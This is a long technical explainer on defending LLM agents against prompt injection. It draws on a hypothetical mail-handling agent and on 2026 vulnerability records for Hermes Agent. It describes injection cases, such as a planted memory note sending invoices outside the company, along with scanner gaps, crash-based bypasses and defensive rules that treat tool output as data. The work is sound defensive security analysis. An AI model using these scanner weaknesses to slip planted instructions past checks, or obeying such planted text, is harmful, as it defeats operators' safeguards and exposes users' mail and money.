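Base64 encoding converts the text into an alphabet of 64 characters, and the model has to decode it. The encoded text can't contain a recognisable closing tag, and Chrome for Developers considers the method suitable for high risk. But Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so the text grows by about 33%, and Chrome for Developers estimates a similar increase in tokens. A tool result of 6,000 tokens would take up about 8,000. Developers also have to check that their model still answers well with encoded text.

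The program needs to know which text to mark. WebMCP lets websites offer tools to agents in the browser, and Chrome for Developers (2026) asks the people who build these tools to set the untrustedContentHint label on any that return user comments or data from elsewhere. The label helps when an honest site carries other people's text, but a malicious site can leave it off, so an agent shouldn't treat unlabelled text as safe.

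Hermes used to pass all tool output to the model as if it were trusted, according to *CVE-2026-9366*, a vulnerability entry by the security company Miggo. The fix applied a shared set of patterns to context files and memory, but for tools that fetch outside content, it put delimiters around the output and told the model to treat it as data. With thousands of tool results a day, marking them this way avoids most of the burden calculated above.

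It is uncertain how much protection marking gives. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a label has limited influence on how a model represents what it reads. Microsoft says that telling a model to treat text as data makes known attacks succeed less often but cannot guarantee that it will stop new ones. Chrome for Developers likewise classes both methods as probabilistic. Marking adds little enough overhead to use on every channel that carries outside text, but a developer would be unwise to drop other checks because of it.

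### When nobody is present to answer

Porter reads the invoices address at night, when a question to Marta would wait until morning. If the program treats no reply as approval, an attacker only has to send the email late. The program should therefore refuse by default.

Hermes follows this principle for dangerous commands. In a conversation, it waits five minutes for an answer and denies the command if none comes. In scheduled jobs, one-off queries and most sessions that another program starts, it denies the command at once and leaves the agent to find another way, unless the user has already approved that kind of command permanently. The approval prompt should make clear that choosing "always" also applies to scheduled jobs.

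Some decisions can wait for human review. For example, Hermes users can turn on approval for memory writes. According to Nous Research, the program then holds any note from outside the interactive command line until a person reviews it. The delay matters little because Hermes wouldn't load the note before the next session anyway.

A scanner can also fail. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a scanner that checks the output of automated workflows. GitHub does not apply the output if the scanner finds a threat or if the scanner itself fails, for instance because of a network fault. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the scanner by crashing it.

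Refusing can also cause harm. If one flagged email stopped Porter's night run, anyone who knew the invoices address could stop the company from processing its bills. Porter should set aside flagged emails, process the others and list any it set aside in a morning report. Stopping everything makes more sense for a workflow with a single output, since there is no other work to continue.

### Writing the policy down

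The developers can now record their choices in a policy table. MolTrust, in a post about trust in skills, quotes one that Hermes uses when it installs skills. The rows are the skill's source and the columns are the scan's verdict, which can be safe, caution or dangerous. If the verdict is caution, Hermes installs a skill from a trusted source and blocks one from the wider community. If the verdict is dangerous, Hermes blocks both, but it asks the user about a skill that the agent itself wrote. MolTrust approves of the scan but doubts that the trust levels will scale.

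That table gives a response for every combination but not the reasons, which a reviewer needs to tell a deliberate difference from an oversight. Hermes, for example, skips its check on dangerous commands when they run inside a container, an isolated environment on the same machine or a remote one. Nous Research's stated reason is that the container is the security boundary and destructive commands inside it can't harm the host. Reviewers can test that claim, and if it stops being true for some kind of container, Hermes has to run the check there too.

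Consistency, as defined earlier, concerns verdicts, so two channels can flag the same sentence and respond differently while still being consistent. Porter's developers declare those differences as well, because a channel that flags text but lets it through protects the model no better than one that never checks.

To keep their table short, the developers group seven channels under "incoming text": tool results, retrieved documents, summaries, messages from other agents, email subjects inside stored prompts, old conversations, and descriptions of the calendar supplier's tools. Every rule has a response on every channel, so they can later turn each row into an automated test.

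| Rule | Channel | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | System prompt; descriptions of Porter's own tools | No scan while Porter runs; code review before release | Only the developers write this text, and it changes only with a release |
| Attempts to override earlier instructions | All other channels except typed prompts and summaries | Block the item and leave a notice | Honest authors rarely write this; a trial on tool results gave about one false alarm a day |
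| Attempts to override earlier instructions | Typed prompts | Ask the sender | Staff paste in newsletters that quote attacks, and the sender is there to answer |
| Attempts to override earlier instructions | Summaries | Make the summary again without the flagged message | Blocking it would lose the whole conversation |
| Hidden text and invisible characters | All scanned channels | Remove them, except characters that emoji or a written language needs | A person reading the text would not miss them |
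| Standing instructions about mail | Typed prompts; context file; scheduled prompts that staff wrote | Allow | These people may give Porter such instructions |
| Standing instructions about mail | Memory; skills; scheduled prompts that Porter wrote | Ask a person | The text lasts for months, and the rule raises about one question a day |
| Standing instructions about mail | Incoming text | Log the match; ask before Porter sends mail to a new address | The rule raises about 50 false alarms a day, too many to review |
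| Passwords and keys | Memory; skills; scheduled prompts | Refuse to save or install, and name the rule | The author can take the password out and try again |
| Passwords and keys | All other scanned channels | Let the text through; mask the password in the archive | Some tasks need the password, but the archive keeps text for a year |
| None; applies to all text | Incoming text except tool descriptions; notes that Porter saved after reading incoming text | Mark as untrusted data | Marking costs little and works even when a scanner misses something |
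| None; applies to all text | All other scanned channels | No mark | Porter needs to follow this text to do its work |
| Any rule with the response "ask" | Runs with nobody present | Hold the item, continue with the rest and report it in the morning | Silence is not consent, and one email should not stop the run |

The first draft also showed that Porter did not run the rule about mail on messages from the travel-booking agent, and nobody could fill in the reason for this difference. The developers had written the rule before they added that channel and had never connected the two. They deleted the row and turned the rule on for that channel.

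## How a partial fix leaves scanners in disagreement

Porter's developers found their missing rule while filling in a table, and they could turn it on the same day. Users of Hermes Agent learned of similar gaps from public vulnerability records. Five records from May and June 2026 concern how Hermes handled skills, context files, memory and conversation summaries. These records followed a partial fix, which corrects a fault in some of the places that share it but not the rest. The people behind the records and Hermes's developers disagree about whether such a gap is a vulnerability.

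### The Hermes Agent records of 2026

A CVE record is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It lists a product and the affected versions. Companies such as the code host GitLab copy these records into their own databases so that automated tools can warn anyone who has an affected version installed. The Hermes records came through VulDB, a vulnerability database that can issue CVE numbers.

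The first fix was to Skills Guard, the scanner that checks skills before installation. GitHub user YLChen-007 reported that the fix left some of the scanner's rules unchanged and, in a separate report, that other code did not use a stronger version already in the codebase.

The first record, CVE-2026-9353, concerns other rules in Skills Guard. It appeared on 24 May, according to GCVE (2026), a European catalogue of vulnerabilities. Two days later, GitLab published *CVE-2026-9353* (2026) and an advisory for CVE-2026-9366, which concerns the scanner for context files.

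Nous Research released version 0.15.0 on 28 May, and GitLab lists it as the fix for both. The release notes, *Hermes Agent v0.15.0 (2026.5.28)* (2026), list a change to the rules in Skills Guard and another that introduced the shared library of patterns. Until then, according to Miggo, the context-file and memory scanners each used their own patterns.

The same release notes list a change that brought the memory rules "to parity with skills guard". That change is proposal number 9151 on GitHub, and the change to Skills Guard is number 26852. GitHub numbers proposals in the order people open them, so somebody had probably noticed that the memory rules were weaker long before the first record appeared.

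Three more records followed on 1 June. CVE-2026-10223 concerns memory, and its record appeared four days after the repaired version was released. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10223* (2026) links to the same code change as GitLab's advisory on context files, so one change closed both gaps. CVE-2026-10220 concerns the tool that opens an installed skill for the model to read, and CVE-2026-10221 concerns conversation summaries.

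| Record | What it concerns | Published in 2026 | Affected versions | Fixed version | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-9353 | Skill scanner | 24 May | All before 0.15.0 | 0.15.0 | Fixed |
| CVE-2026-9366 | Context files | 26 May (GitLab's advisory) | All before 0.15.0 | 0.15.0 | Fixed |
| CVE-2026-10220 | Skill viewing | 1 June | Up to 2026.4.30 | None listed | No fix recorded by 15 June |
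| CVE-2026-10221 | Conversation summaries | 1 June | All up to 0.19.0 | None listed | No fix recorded by 12 August |
| CVE-2026-10223 | Memory | 1 June | All before 0.15.0 | 0.15.0 | Fixed |

Each Hermes release has two version numbers, a date such as 2026.5.28 and a package number such as 0.15.0. The text of CVE-2026-9353 names versions up to 2026.4.23, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2509* (2026), an entry in a database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages, lists both 0.13.0 and 0.14.0 as affected. Version 0.14.0 came out on 16 May, so someone using it could wrongly conclude from the CVE text that they were safe.

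The list for skill viewing is odder. *CVE-2026-10220 (GCVE-0-2026-10220)* (2026), the full copy of the record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, contains 31 affected versions, from 2026.4.0 to 2026.4.30. April has no day 0, so whoever filled in the list seems to have counted through the month instead of checking releases. The list does not show whether versions from May onwards are affected. By mid-June the US National Vulnerability Database had marked the entry "Deferred", meaning its analysts did not plan to work on it.

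The databases contradict each other on conversation summaries. PT Security's *PT-2026-45253* (2026) recommends any version later than 0.12.0. But GitLab's *CVE-2026-10221* (2026) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3577* (2026) list every version up to 0.19.0 as affected, so a user who followed PT Security's advice could have installed an affected release and assumed it was safe.

GitLab's advisory also links to a code change, which may be the repair. GitLab last edited the advisory on 28 July, and Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.20.1 (2026.8.13)* (2026) dates the release of version 0.20.0 to 3 August. More versions have followed, including a test build of 0.23.4 from late November, listed in Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026). The databases don't mention these versions, so a user has to check the code or ask the developers to find out whether the last two gaps are still open.

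### Is a gap in a scanner a vulnerability?

All five records classify the gaps as injection weaknesses. They also share a sentence claiming that someone contacted the vendor early and that it "did not respond in any way".

Nous Research, by contrast, treats such gaps as ordinary bugs. In a July 2026 copy of its *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, the only security boundary against a hostile model is the operating system, which can confine the agent to certain files and network addresses. Everything that runs inside the agent's own process, including approval prompts and pattern scanners, counts as a heuristic. If someone gets text past Skills Guard, Nous Research welcomes a public issue or a proposed fix, but it does not handle the report privately or publish an advisory.

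An earlier copy of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026), from April, instead calls the approval system "a core security boundary" and does not mention scanner bypasses. The records appeared between the dates of the two copies, so it is unclear which policy was in force when they appeared. The difference may not matter much, because the April policy already excluded prompt injection unless it led to a concrete bypass of the approval system, the limits on tools or the container. Text that merely got past a scanner would probably have fallen outside both versions.

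The claim that the vendor did not respond is hard to check. The timeline in CIRCL's copy of CVE-2026-10220 has three entries, all dated 31 May, for the disclosure, the creation of VulDB's entry and its last update. None shows when anyone contacted Nous Research, so readers can't tell how long the company had to answer.

For CVE-2026-9353, the claim is also misleading. GitLab links that record to a code change, and Nous Research credits the change to YLChen-007, the account that published the reports. So the developers had accepted a fix from the person who found the gap, and they released it four days after the record appeared. They may still have left an email unanswered, but a reader of the record would think they had done nothing.

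The severity scores are also somewhat doubtful. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 based on the answers to a few standard questions. Four of the five records score 7.3, which counts as high, and all four have identical answers: the attacker works over a network and needs no account or user action. The memory record scores 6.3 because its author assumed that the attacker needs an account.

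The skill scanner's score seems wrong about user involvement, since a person normally has to choose to install a skill. The scores also count a scanner's miss on any channel as a completed attack, though harm also requires the model to follow the planted text, which it often doesn't, and the agent to have a tool that can do damage.

The records do have one practical advantage over ordinary bug reports because they reach users. If a company that runs GitLab's dependency scanner has an affected version of Hermes, it gets an alert that lists the version to install. Few people who run an agent read all its release notes, and those for 0.15.0 cover 747 merged changes. Without a record, many users would have had no reason to install that version soon.

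Nous Research is right that scanners can't be a security boundary. If every rewording that got past a scanner counted as a vulnerability, there would be no end to the CVE records, and users would learn to ignore them.

But the policy depends on a setup that many users won't have. By default, Hermes runs commands directly on the user's machine. Nous Research asks operators to isolate the entire program if it reads the open web or incoming email, and says the default setup is outside the supported security posture when it handles such input. A person who installs Hermes, keeps the default settings and asks for a summary of a web page is therefore using it in an unsupported way. For them, the scanners and approval prompts are most of the protection available.

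Isolation also doesn't prevent some harms. Suppose Porter runs in a container that can reach only the mail server and the calendar, and an attacker plants a note in its memory with instructions to email invoices to an outside address. The container won't stop the email, because Porter needs to send email to do its job. The memory scanner might have stopped it, so a gap in that scanner matters even when the container works perfectly.

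The company's own documentation also weakens its position. Nous Research says its security page covers "every security boundary" and lists context-file scanning as one of eight layers of protection. Under the policy, the company accepts reports of code that behaves contrary to the documentation or to an operator's reasonable expectations. An operator who has read the security page might reasonably expect Hermes to catch in a context file what it catches in a skill. The policy's explicit exclusion of scanner bypasses presumably overrides this general clause, but an operator would have to read both documents to find that out.

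The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability partly as a set of conditions that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. By that definition, whether a scanner's failure to detect something is a vulnerability depends on what its developers have promised. It is a vulnerability if they said users could rely on the check, but not if they described the scanner as best-effort.

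Neither side distinguishes between two kinds of miss. If no scanner in a release flags a harmful text, the miss reflects the limits of scanning, and better rules can reduce such misses but not eliminate them. If one scanner flags the text and another lets it through with no declared difference between them, the developers have already decided that the text is harmful and written code that detects it. The remaining work is finite, so it is reasonable to expect them to finish it promptly, whichever label they use.

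Porter's developers could write a short policy in advance on when a scanner gap is a bug and when it is a vulnerability. They would normally treat a gap as a bug, fix any disagreement between channels in the next release, and describe the fix in the release notes. They would treat it as a vulnerability if they had told users in the documentation to rely on the check, or if a report showed planted text leading to a loss of money, mail or files.

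### How five copies of a rule drift apart

Suppose Porter's code contains five copies of one rule, in the scanners for mail, memory, the staff handbook, conversation summaries and skills. The rule flags standing instructions to send the firm's invoices to an outside address. The mail team discovers that it misses a paragraph giving the same instruction for account statements, so they widen their copy to cover statements. When the same paragraph arrives through the other four channels, their scanners still miss it.

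The memory scanner misses it because a developer copied its rule from the mail scanner a year earlier, and nothing in the program connects the two copies. The mail team's change is correct and passes its tests, which cover only mail.

Copies like this can diverge widely. *Changelog* (2026), the release history of another scanner for AI agents, describes two versions of the scanner's detection code in different programming languages, one with 307 patterns and the other with 141. Connecting the smaller version would have silently removed 166 patterns from the checks, but the developers noticed the gap first. A single release in April 2026 had added 13 patterns, so an unmaintained copy can fall behind quickly.

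The handbook scanner has the new wording but still misses the paragraph because it normalises text differently. The handbook is a PDF, and the program that extracts its text has left "state-" at the end of one line and "ments" at the start of the next. The mail scanner rejoins divided words before it looks for patterns, but the handbook scanner doesn't. Accented letters cause a similar problem, since a computer can store é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. A pattern written in one form won't match text in the other unless the program first converts both to the same form. The normalisation code is often in a different file from the rule, so a reviewer who compares only the two copies of the rule will find them identical.

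The scanner that checks conversations before Porter summarises them has the right wording and normalisation, but it checks only the first 4,000 characters. If a planted paragraph is equally likely to be anywhere in a 20,000-character conversation, there is about a one-in-five chance that the scanner will check it.

Splitting the conversation into segments would cover all of it, but a boundary might cut through the sentence that matters. If a segment holds *m* tokens and the sentence has *k* tokens at a random position, a boundary falls inside it with probability

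(*k* − 1) / *m*.

If segments don't overlap, a 40-token sentence has about a 7.6% chance of being split between segments of 512 tokens and a 1.9% chance with segments of 2,048. Two scanners with the same rule and different segment sizes will therefore disagree about some documents. If neighbouring segments share at least *k* − 1 tokens, every sentence of up to *k* tokens appears whole in at least one segment.

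Another team maintains the skill scanner, and the mail team can't change its code. The mail team could ask for the change, but first they would have to know that the skill scanner contains the rule. The other team might also have good reasons to wait, such as a release due the same week.

That team also uses a different version of Porter's classifier. Both scanners back up the pattern with the classifier and flag anything that scores at least 0.8. The mail scanner's newer version gives the paragraph 0.86, while the skills scanner's older version gives it 0.74, so only the mail scanner flags it. Using the same threshold doesn't make the scanners consistent, because the two versions score on different scales. Suppose a trial on harmless text shows that the newer version has a 1% false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.8 and the older one at 0.7. With those thresholds, both scanners would flag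 the paragraph. Even with a single version, scanners with different thresholds will disagree about every text that scores between the two thresholds.

A sixth disagreement appears in May, when Porter starts to transcribe voicemail. The program scans only the channels on a list, and the developer who adds voicemail doesn't know about the list, so transcripts go to the model unchecked. Nobody has any reason to look because the new feature works. Comparing the five copies wouldn't reveal the problem either, because voicemail has no copy.

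Some differences between scanners are deliberate. In version 0.15.0, Nous Research separated part of the scanner for scheduled jobs because ordinary wording in skills was triggering its rules about stolen data. Unless developers record that such a difference is deliberate, someone may later copy the stricter rules back and restore the false alarms.

Even careful developers will miss some copies. If a fix has to reach *n* copies, and developers update each one independently with probability *q*, the fix reaches all of them with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. With five copies and *q* = 0.9, that is about 59%, so about four fixes in ten leave at least one copy out of date. The chance that five such fixes all reach every copy is about 7%. Real omissions are not independent, because a developer who searches the whole codebase will tend to find all the copies and one who doesn't search will find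 none, but the calculation still shows why asking developers to remember isn't enough.

### How often security fixes are incomplete

Research on ordinary software suggests that partial fixes are common. The largest study is probably Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), which examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They found that 7% of the fixes did not completely remove the vulnerability, and that nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. The 7% is probably too low, because researchers can count a fix as incomplete only after someone discovers what it missed.

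Studies of bugs in general give higher figures. Park, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *An Empirical Study of Supplementary Bug Fixes*, examined three large projects, Mozilla and two parts of the Eclipse programming environment, and found that 22% to 33% of resolved bugs took more than one attempt to fix. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system, and judged at least 14.8% to 24.4% of them incorrect. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on the affected files before, which bears on the problem of separate owners.

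Attackers exploit the flaws that incomplete fixes leave behind. In *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), Maddie Stone of Google reviewed the 41 vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in 2022 before a fix was available. Of these, 17 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. The count covers only flaws that attackers chose to use and that defenders caught them using, so it doesn't measure how often fixes are incomplete. But it suggests that attackers find it worthwhile to study old reports and fixes.

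Partial fixes are a reason to be cautious about Nous Research's practice of sending scanner gaps to a public tracker. Li and Paxson found that people who watch open-source repositories can often learn of a vulnerability weeks or months before its public disclosure. A public change to one of Porter's five copies would show an attacker what the other four may still miss. The developers could avoid this by keeping the report private until they had checked all the channels, which wouldn't require calling the gap a vulnerability.

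None of these studies covers scanners for LLM agents, and their rates may not carry over, because a fix for an ordinary flaw can be complete but a scanner rule will always miss some rewording. Whether a fix has reached every channel that needs it is a better question because it has a definite answer.

Park and colleagues also tested whether repeated fixes happen because developers forget to update copied code. Only 9% to 25% of the later patches, depending on the project, resembled the first one. The others had different causes, such as a condition the developer had handled wrongly, and 14% to 15% of the files in later patches had no direct connection to the code the first patch changed. A search for the old wording of Porter's rule would find the copy in the memory scanner, but not the missing normalisation in the handbook scanner or the voicemail channel that has no rule.

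## Finding gaps by code review

Reviewers can often catch a partial fix before release, because most of what separates Porter's scanners is in its code. They can start from the fix and look for other places with the same fault, or they can start from the incoming text and follow it to the model. The mail team's change is short enough to take through both procedures:

```
 # mail_scanner.py
-FINANCE_RECORDS = ["invoice"]
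+FINANCE_RECORDS = ["invoice", "account statement"]
```

The rule flags standing instructions to send anything on this list to an outside address.

### Searching outward from a fix

Security teams call this kind of search variant analysis. GitHub defines it as using a known vulnerability as a seed to find similar problems. Microsoft (2018) says it works out the root cause, writes queries to find similar code, sorts the results and passes the real faults to engineers. Its security team tries to fix all the variants at once, and keeps the queries in a central store and reruns them later.

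*Variant Analysis*, a skill that the security company Trail of Bits publishes for coding agents, divides the work into five steps that people can also follow.

The first step is to state why the code is wrong. The mail team's reviewers write, "The rule recognises financial records by a fixed list of names, and Porter can send records that are not on the list." "The mail scanner missed account statements" would describe only the symptom. From the cause, the reviewers can see that they should check other lists and that the fix is too narrow, because Porter can also send payslips. They add payslips before going further. Stone (2022) recommends finding the root cause first because a fix made without it may stop only the demonstration attack.

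Next, the reviewers write a search that matches only the known fault and run it on the old code. If the search finds nothing, they have misunderstood the fault, and any wider search based on that misunderstanding will also be wrong.

They then widen the search in two steps, changing one element each time and reading every match. When they drop the variable's name, they find the memory scanner, where the list is called DOCS. When they look for any scanner pattern containing "invoice", they find the handbook, summary and skill scanners. A search for the word in all of Porter's code returns 60 matches, mostly email templates and code that reads due dates. Trail of Bits advises stopping once more than half the matches are noise. The last step is to decide which matches are real faults and how serious each one is.

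The skill scanner is in another team's repository, so the reviewers would have missed it if they had searched only their own. Trail of Bits lists narrow scope first among the reasons such searches fail. GitHub's *Multi-repository variant analysis* (2023) describes how to run one query across many repositories, including private ones that the developer can read and that have code scanning enabled.

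*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection* (2025), a study of incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel, found that one root cause was that developers overlooked similar modules. The researchers used patterns from earlier fixes to search the kernel and found two more incomplete ones. Two is a small number for a codebase of that size, but people had missed both. Outsiders can use the same method. In *Every CVE Unlocks Another One*, the security researcher shmulc describes finding two vulnerabilities in the download manager pyLoad after reading about ten earlier ones.

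### What to compare between two scanners

The search found five scanners, but the handbook and summary scanners already had the new wording and still missed the paragraph about account statements. To find out why, the reviewers follow that paragraph through the mail scanner and each of the others, line by line, until it reaches the model. They compare six things:

| What to compare | What to look for in the code |
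|---|---|
| Rules | Patterns, word lists, classifier versions and thresholds |
| Normalisation | Which conversions run, and whether they run before the rules |
| Portion inspected | Length limits, segment size and overlap, and any fields or file types the scanner skips |
| Order of checking and truncation | Whether the model receives the same text that the scanner checked |
| Response | What the calling code does with a match |
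| Failure | What happens after a crash or timeout, or when the text is too long |

The order of checking and truncation is easy to get wrong. Checking the whole text before shortening it, as Hermes does with context files, is safe, although the program may block a file over a sentence it would have cut anyway. Checking after shortening is also safe if the program sends the model the same shortened text. It is dangerous to shorten a copy for the scanner and send the original to the model, as Porter's summary scanner does when it checks the first 4,000 characters of a conversation.

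Reviewers also have to read the code that calls the scanner and compare how each channel responds to a match, because that code might log the match and then process the input as usual.

Differences in how scanners handle failures rarely show up in ordinary use. When the classifier times out, Porter's mail scanner returns an empty list of findings, which the program treats as a clean result, but the memory scanner returns an error and the program refuses to save the note. Reviewers can find such differences by searching for the error-handling code and checking what each scanner returns from it.

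The reviewers then record what they did about each place:

| Place | What the reviewers found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mail scanner | Short list; a timeout counts as clean | Changed |
| Memory scanner | Short list under another name | Changed |
| Handbook scanner | No payslips; doesn't rejoin divided words | Changed to use the mail scanner's list and normalisation |
| Summary scanner | No payslips; checks only 4,000 characters | Changed to use the new list and check the whole conversation in overlapping segments |
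| Skill scanner | Short list and an older classifier | Left alone until the other team's release on Friday; the mail team will check it on Monday |
| Approval for mail to new addresses | Depends on the recipient, whatever the email contains | Unaffected |
| Context file | No such rule | Left alone because the office manager may give standing instructions about mail |

The entries for unaffected places save the next reviewer from repeating the work. The reviewers give a reason for each place they left alone, as in the policy table. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), draft guidance on secure development from the US standards institute, recommends recording the reasons for approved exceptions and re-evaluating them periodically. For example, the reason for the context-file exception would no longer hold if the office manager's folder were opened to all staff.

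### Following text to the model

Reviewers trace text through the program to find the voicemail channel, which has no rule to search for. They follow each source in the inventory through the functions that handle it to the request the program sends to the model. They also work backwards from each request, in case the inventory is out of date. Porter's inventory is out of date because nobody added voicemail to it.

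Working backwards, they reach this function:

```
def add_input(channel, text):
    if channel in SCANNED:
        text = scan(channel, text)
    window.append(text)
```

All of Porter's incoming text, including voicemail transcripts, passes through this function. A reviewer in a hurry might see the call to the scanner and miss that the SCANNED list omits voicemail. The reviewers add voicemail to the list, connect the channel to the corrected rule and add a row to their record.

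For a larger program, it helps to draw a graph with an arrow wherever one piece of code passes text to another. The reviewer then deletes all the checks from the graph. Every route has a check exactly when no source can still reach the model. This is much quicker than listing the routes, because ten successive two-way branches give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 routes. In Porter's graph, the branch that skips the scanner needs its own arrow, or deleting the scanner would appear to cut off voicemail too.

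A route that passes this test has a check somewhere on it, but the check may be poor, so the reviewer also has to apply the comparison list to it.

### Automating the trace with taint analysis

Static taint analysis automates much of this tracing without running the program. A developer tells the tool which values come from outside (sources), which operations need protection (sinks) and which functions make a value safe (sanitisers). The tool marks each source value as tainted, carries the mark through assignments and function calls, and reports any tainted value that can reach a sink without passing through a sanitiser. For Porter, emails and transcripts would be sources, the request to the model would be the sink, and the scanner would count as a sanitiser, although it can miss things.

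GitHub's *System prompt injection* describes a query in CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, that addresses part of the problem by looking for user-controlled values in system prompts and tool descriptions. It recommends moving such values into a user message or accepting only values from a fixed list. GitHub added the query for JavaScript and TypeScript in July 2026, according to its *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026).

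If Porter were written in either language, the query could find a caller's name inserted into the system prompt. It wouldn't report an unscanned transcript in a user message, because GitHub recommends putting outside text there. Porter's developers would have to write their own query, with the scanner as the sanitiser, to find that gap.

Even then, a tool could give wrong results for the function above. A tool that doesn't track which channel name goes with which call has to treat both branches as possible for every channel, so it reports all of them. A cruder tool that only looks for a scanner nearby would report none. A person can find the actual gaps by comparing SCANNED with the inventory.

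*Agent Audit* (2026) describes an analyser for agent programs that traces data within one function at a time, whereas most of Porter's routes cross several. When the analyser finds a sanitiser, it multiplies the finding's confidence score by 0.2. It counts type checks as sanitisers, but these help only when the program expects a number or another restricted type. They don't stop a planted sentence, which is valid text.

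A static tool can leave much unresolved. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) used one to analyse 67 repositories of agent code in about 51 minutes and found 23,866 places where an agent might perform a sensitive operation, such as running a command. The tool traced a source for 41% of them and found a possible safeguard for 13%.

The other 87% may still have been protected. Cui reproduced a separate set of 22 behaviours, and the safeguards on 20 of them held under the test conditions. Cui also points out that a visible safeguard doesn't prove that an operation is safe. The work is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but the limits it describes apply to any tool that only reads code.

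### Routes that the model chooses

Taint analysis has particular trouble with calls to a language model. The tool carries a mark through an ordinary function by working out from the code how the output depends on the inputs. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, point out that a model call has no such code to read. They report that CodeQL and Semgrep, another static analysis tool, do not treat the model's output as a source, so both tools stop tracking any text that passes through the model.

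Suppose Porter reads an email and the model then writes a terminal command that saves part of the email in the memory folder. The memory file's name appears only in that command. No line of Porter's code connects the mail search to the file, so a tool that looks for such a connection can't find the route.

Developers can instead treat everything the model writes as tainted, the same cautious rule that Porter's inventory uses for memory. Xu and colleagues' data suggest that this rule is usually right about the model itself. In 8,119 pairs of prompt inputs and outputs based on real Python programs, 93% of the inputs influenced the output in some way. The figure may be lower for an agent with a long context window, since much of the text there may be irrelevant to the current task.

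Krishnegowda (2026), in *How I Built a Static Analyzer for Prompt Injection*, similarly assumes that the model could carry text from any tool that reads untrusted material to any tool that can do harm. His analyser flags an agent that has both kinds of tool unless a person must approve the harmful action. It would probably flag Porter because it can read and send email. But the analyser classifies tools by their names and descriptions, so it would miss a tool called "process" that sends email. Krishnegowda has not yet measured its accuracy against a labelled set of programs.

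Another option is to track text while the agent runs. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes labelling each piece of text with its source, then checking the labels whenever the model calls a tool. This would cover the tools the model chose during the test, but not routes that never ran. The design is untested, and developers would still need a rule for labelling what the model writes.

### How accurate automated reviewers are

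Static tools miss many faults of the kinds they were built to find. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgements of LLM-written code. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples and Semgrep found 54%. Based on the paper's figures, CodeQL also flagged about 11% of the secure samples and Semgrep about 31%.

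*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports a similar result for CodeQL, which found 28% of the vulnerabilities in the test projects, while the language model Mistral Large found 78%. CodeQL's reports were correct 63% of the time, and Mistral Large's 78%. These figures imply roughly 17 false alarms from CodeQL and 22 from Mistral Large for every 100 real vulnerabilities, but CodeQL raised fewer mainly because it made far fewer reports.

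Coverage also depends on which faults a tool has rules for. In *PurpCode* (2025), CodeQL detected 4 of 25 critical types of weakness in model-written code, while Amazon's CodeGuru detected 11.

Xu and colleagues ran the test closest to an agent review. They took 353 pairs, each with a prompt input and a dangerous operation later in the program. Three people judged whether an attacker who controlled the input could affect the operation through the model's output, and a majority said yes for 110 pairs. Four language models then judged the same pairs from the code, the prompt and the output.

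The researchers also tested their own method, PRISM, which divides the question in two. Several models first label how each input appears in the output, for instance as copied, summarised or ignored. If the input influences the output at all, another model judges only whether the program passes the output to the dangerous operation. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

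| Reviewer | Real flows found | Harmless pairs flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every flow as dangerous | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 8% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% | 9% | 68% |
| Qwen-3.7+ | 54% | 11% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 68% | 22% | 58% |
| PRISM with GPT-5.5 | 94% | 16% | 73% |

The PRISM row is somewhat uncertain because the paper's error analysis gives 17 false alarms and 17 misses, but its reported percentages imply about 39 false alarms and 7 misses for GPT-5.5.

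The researchers also tested PRISM on six real vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using the code from before and after each fix. PRISM classified all 12 versions correctly. A language model working directly from the code found four of the six faults and wrongly flagged one of the fixed versions. Six cases are too few to estimate accuracy reliably, but the task resembles checking whether a fix worked.

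None of these studies measured how well a tool finds a missing scanner, so their rates give only a rough idea of what Porter's developers could expect. Suppose Porter has 60 routes and three lack a check. A reviewer with Claude Opus 4.8's rates would find one or two of the gaps and raise about five false alarms. The developers could read these reports quickly, but one or two of the routes that weren't flagged would still lack a check.

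PRISM's results suggest that a model reviews better when it gets a narrower question. Porter's developers could give the model one route at a time and ask whether the text can reach the context window without passing through the scanner. Newer models may also do better than those in the table. But with only 60 routes, a person can read them all, and should at least read those the model reports as safe.

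## Finding gaps by automated tests

Automated tests can check all of Porter's routes after every change, whereas a reviewer who reads them learns only how the code stood that day. Tests can also find faults in the running program that nobody would notice in the source code. The most useful test for comparing channels is a parity test, which sends the same text through several channels and compares the results with the declared policy.

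### Building a parity test

The developers first turn Porter's policy table into data that a test can read. Each combination of rule and channel gets an entry with the expected verdict, the response and, for a declared difference, the reason. The table has 20 rules in four groups.

Next they write stand-ins, which are harmless texts that a rule should flag. Antivirus companies have long had one, the EICAR test file, which their products all report as malicious although it does nothing. In Google Cloud's *Test Agent Platform Threat Detection*, developers write the EICAR text to a file inside a test agent and run the file to see whether the detector fires. The test agent has one tool that simulates threats, and developers replace the tool's code for each detector they want to test.

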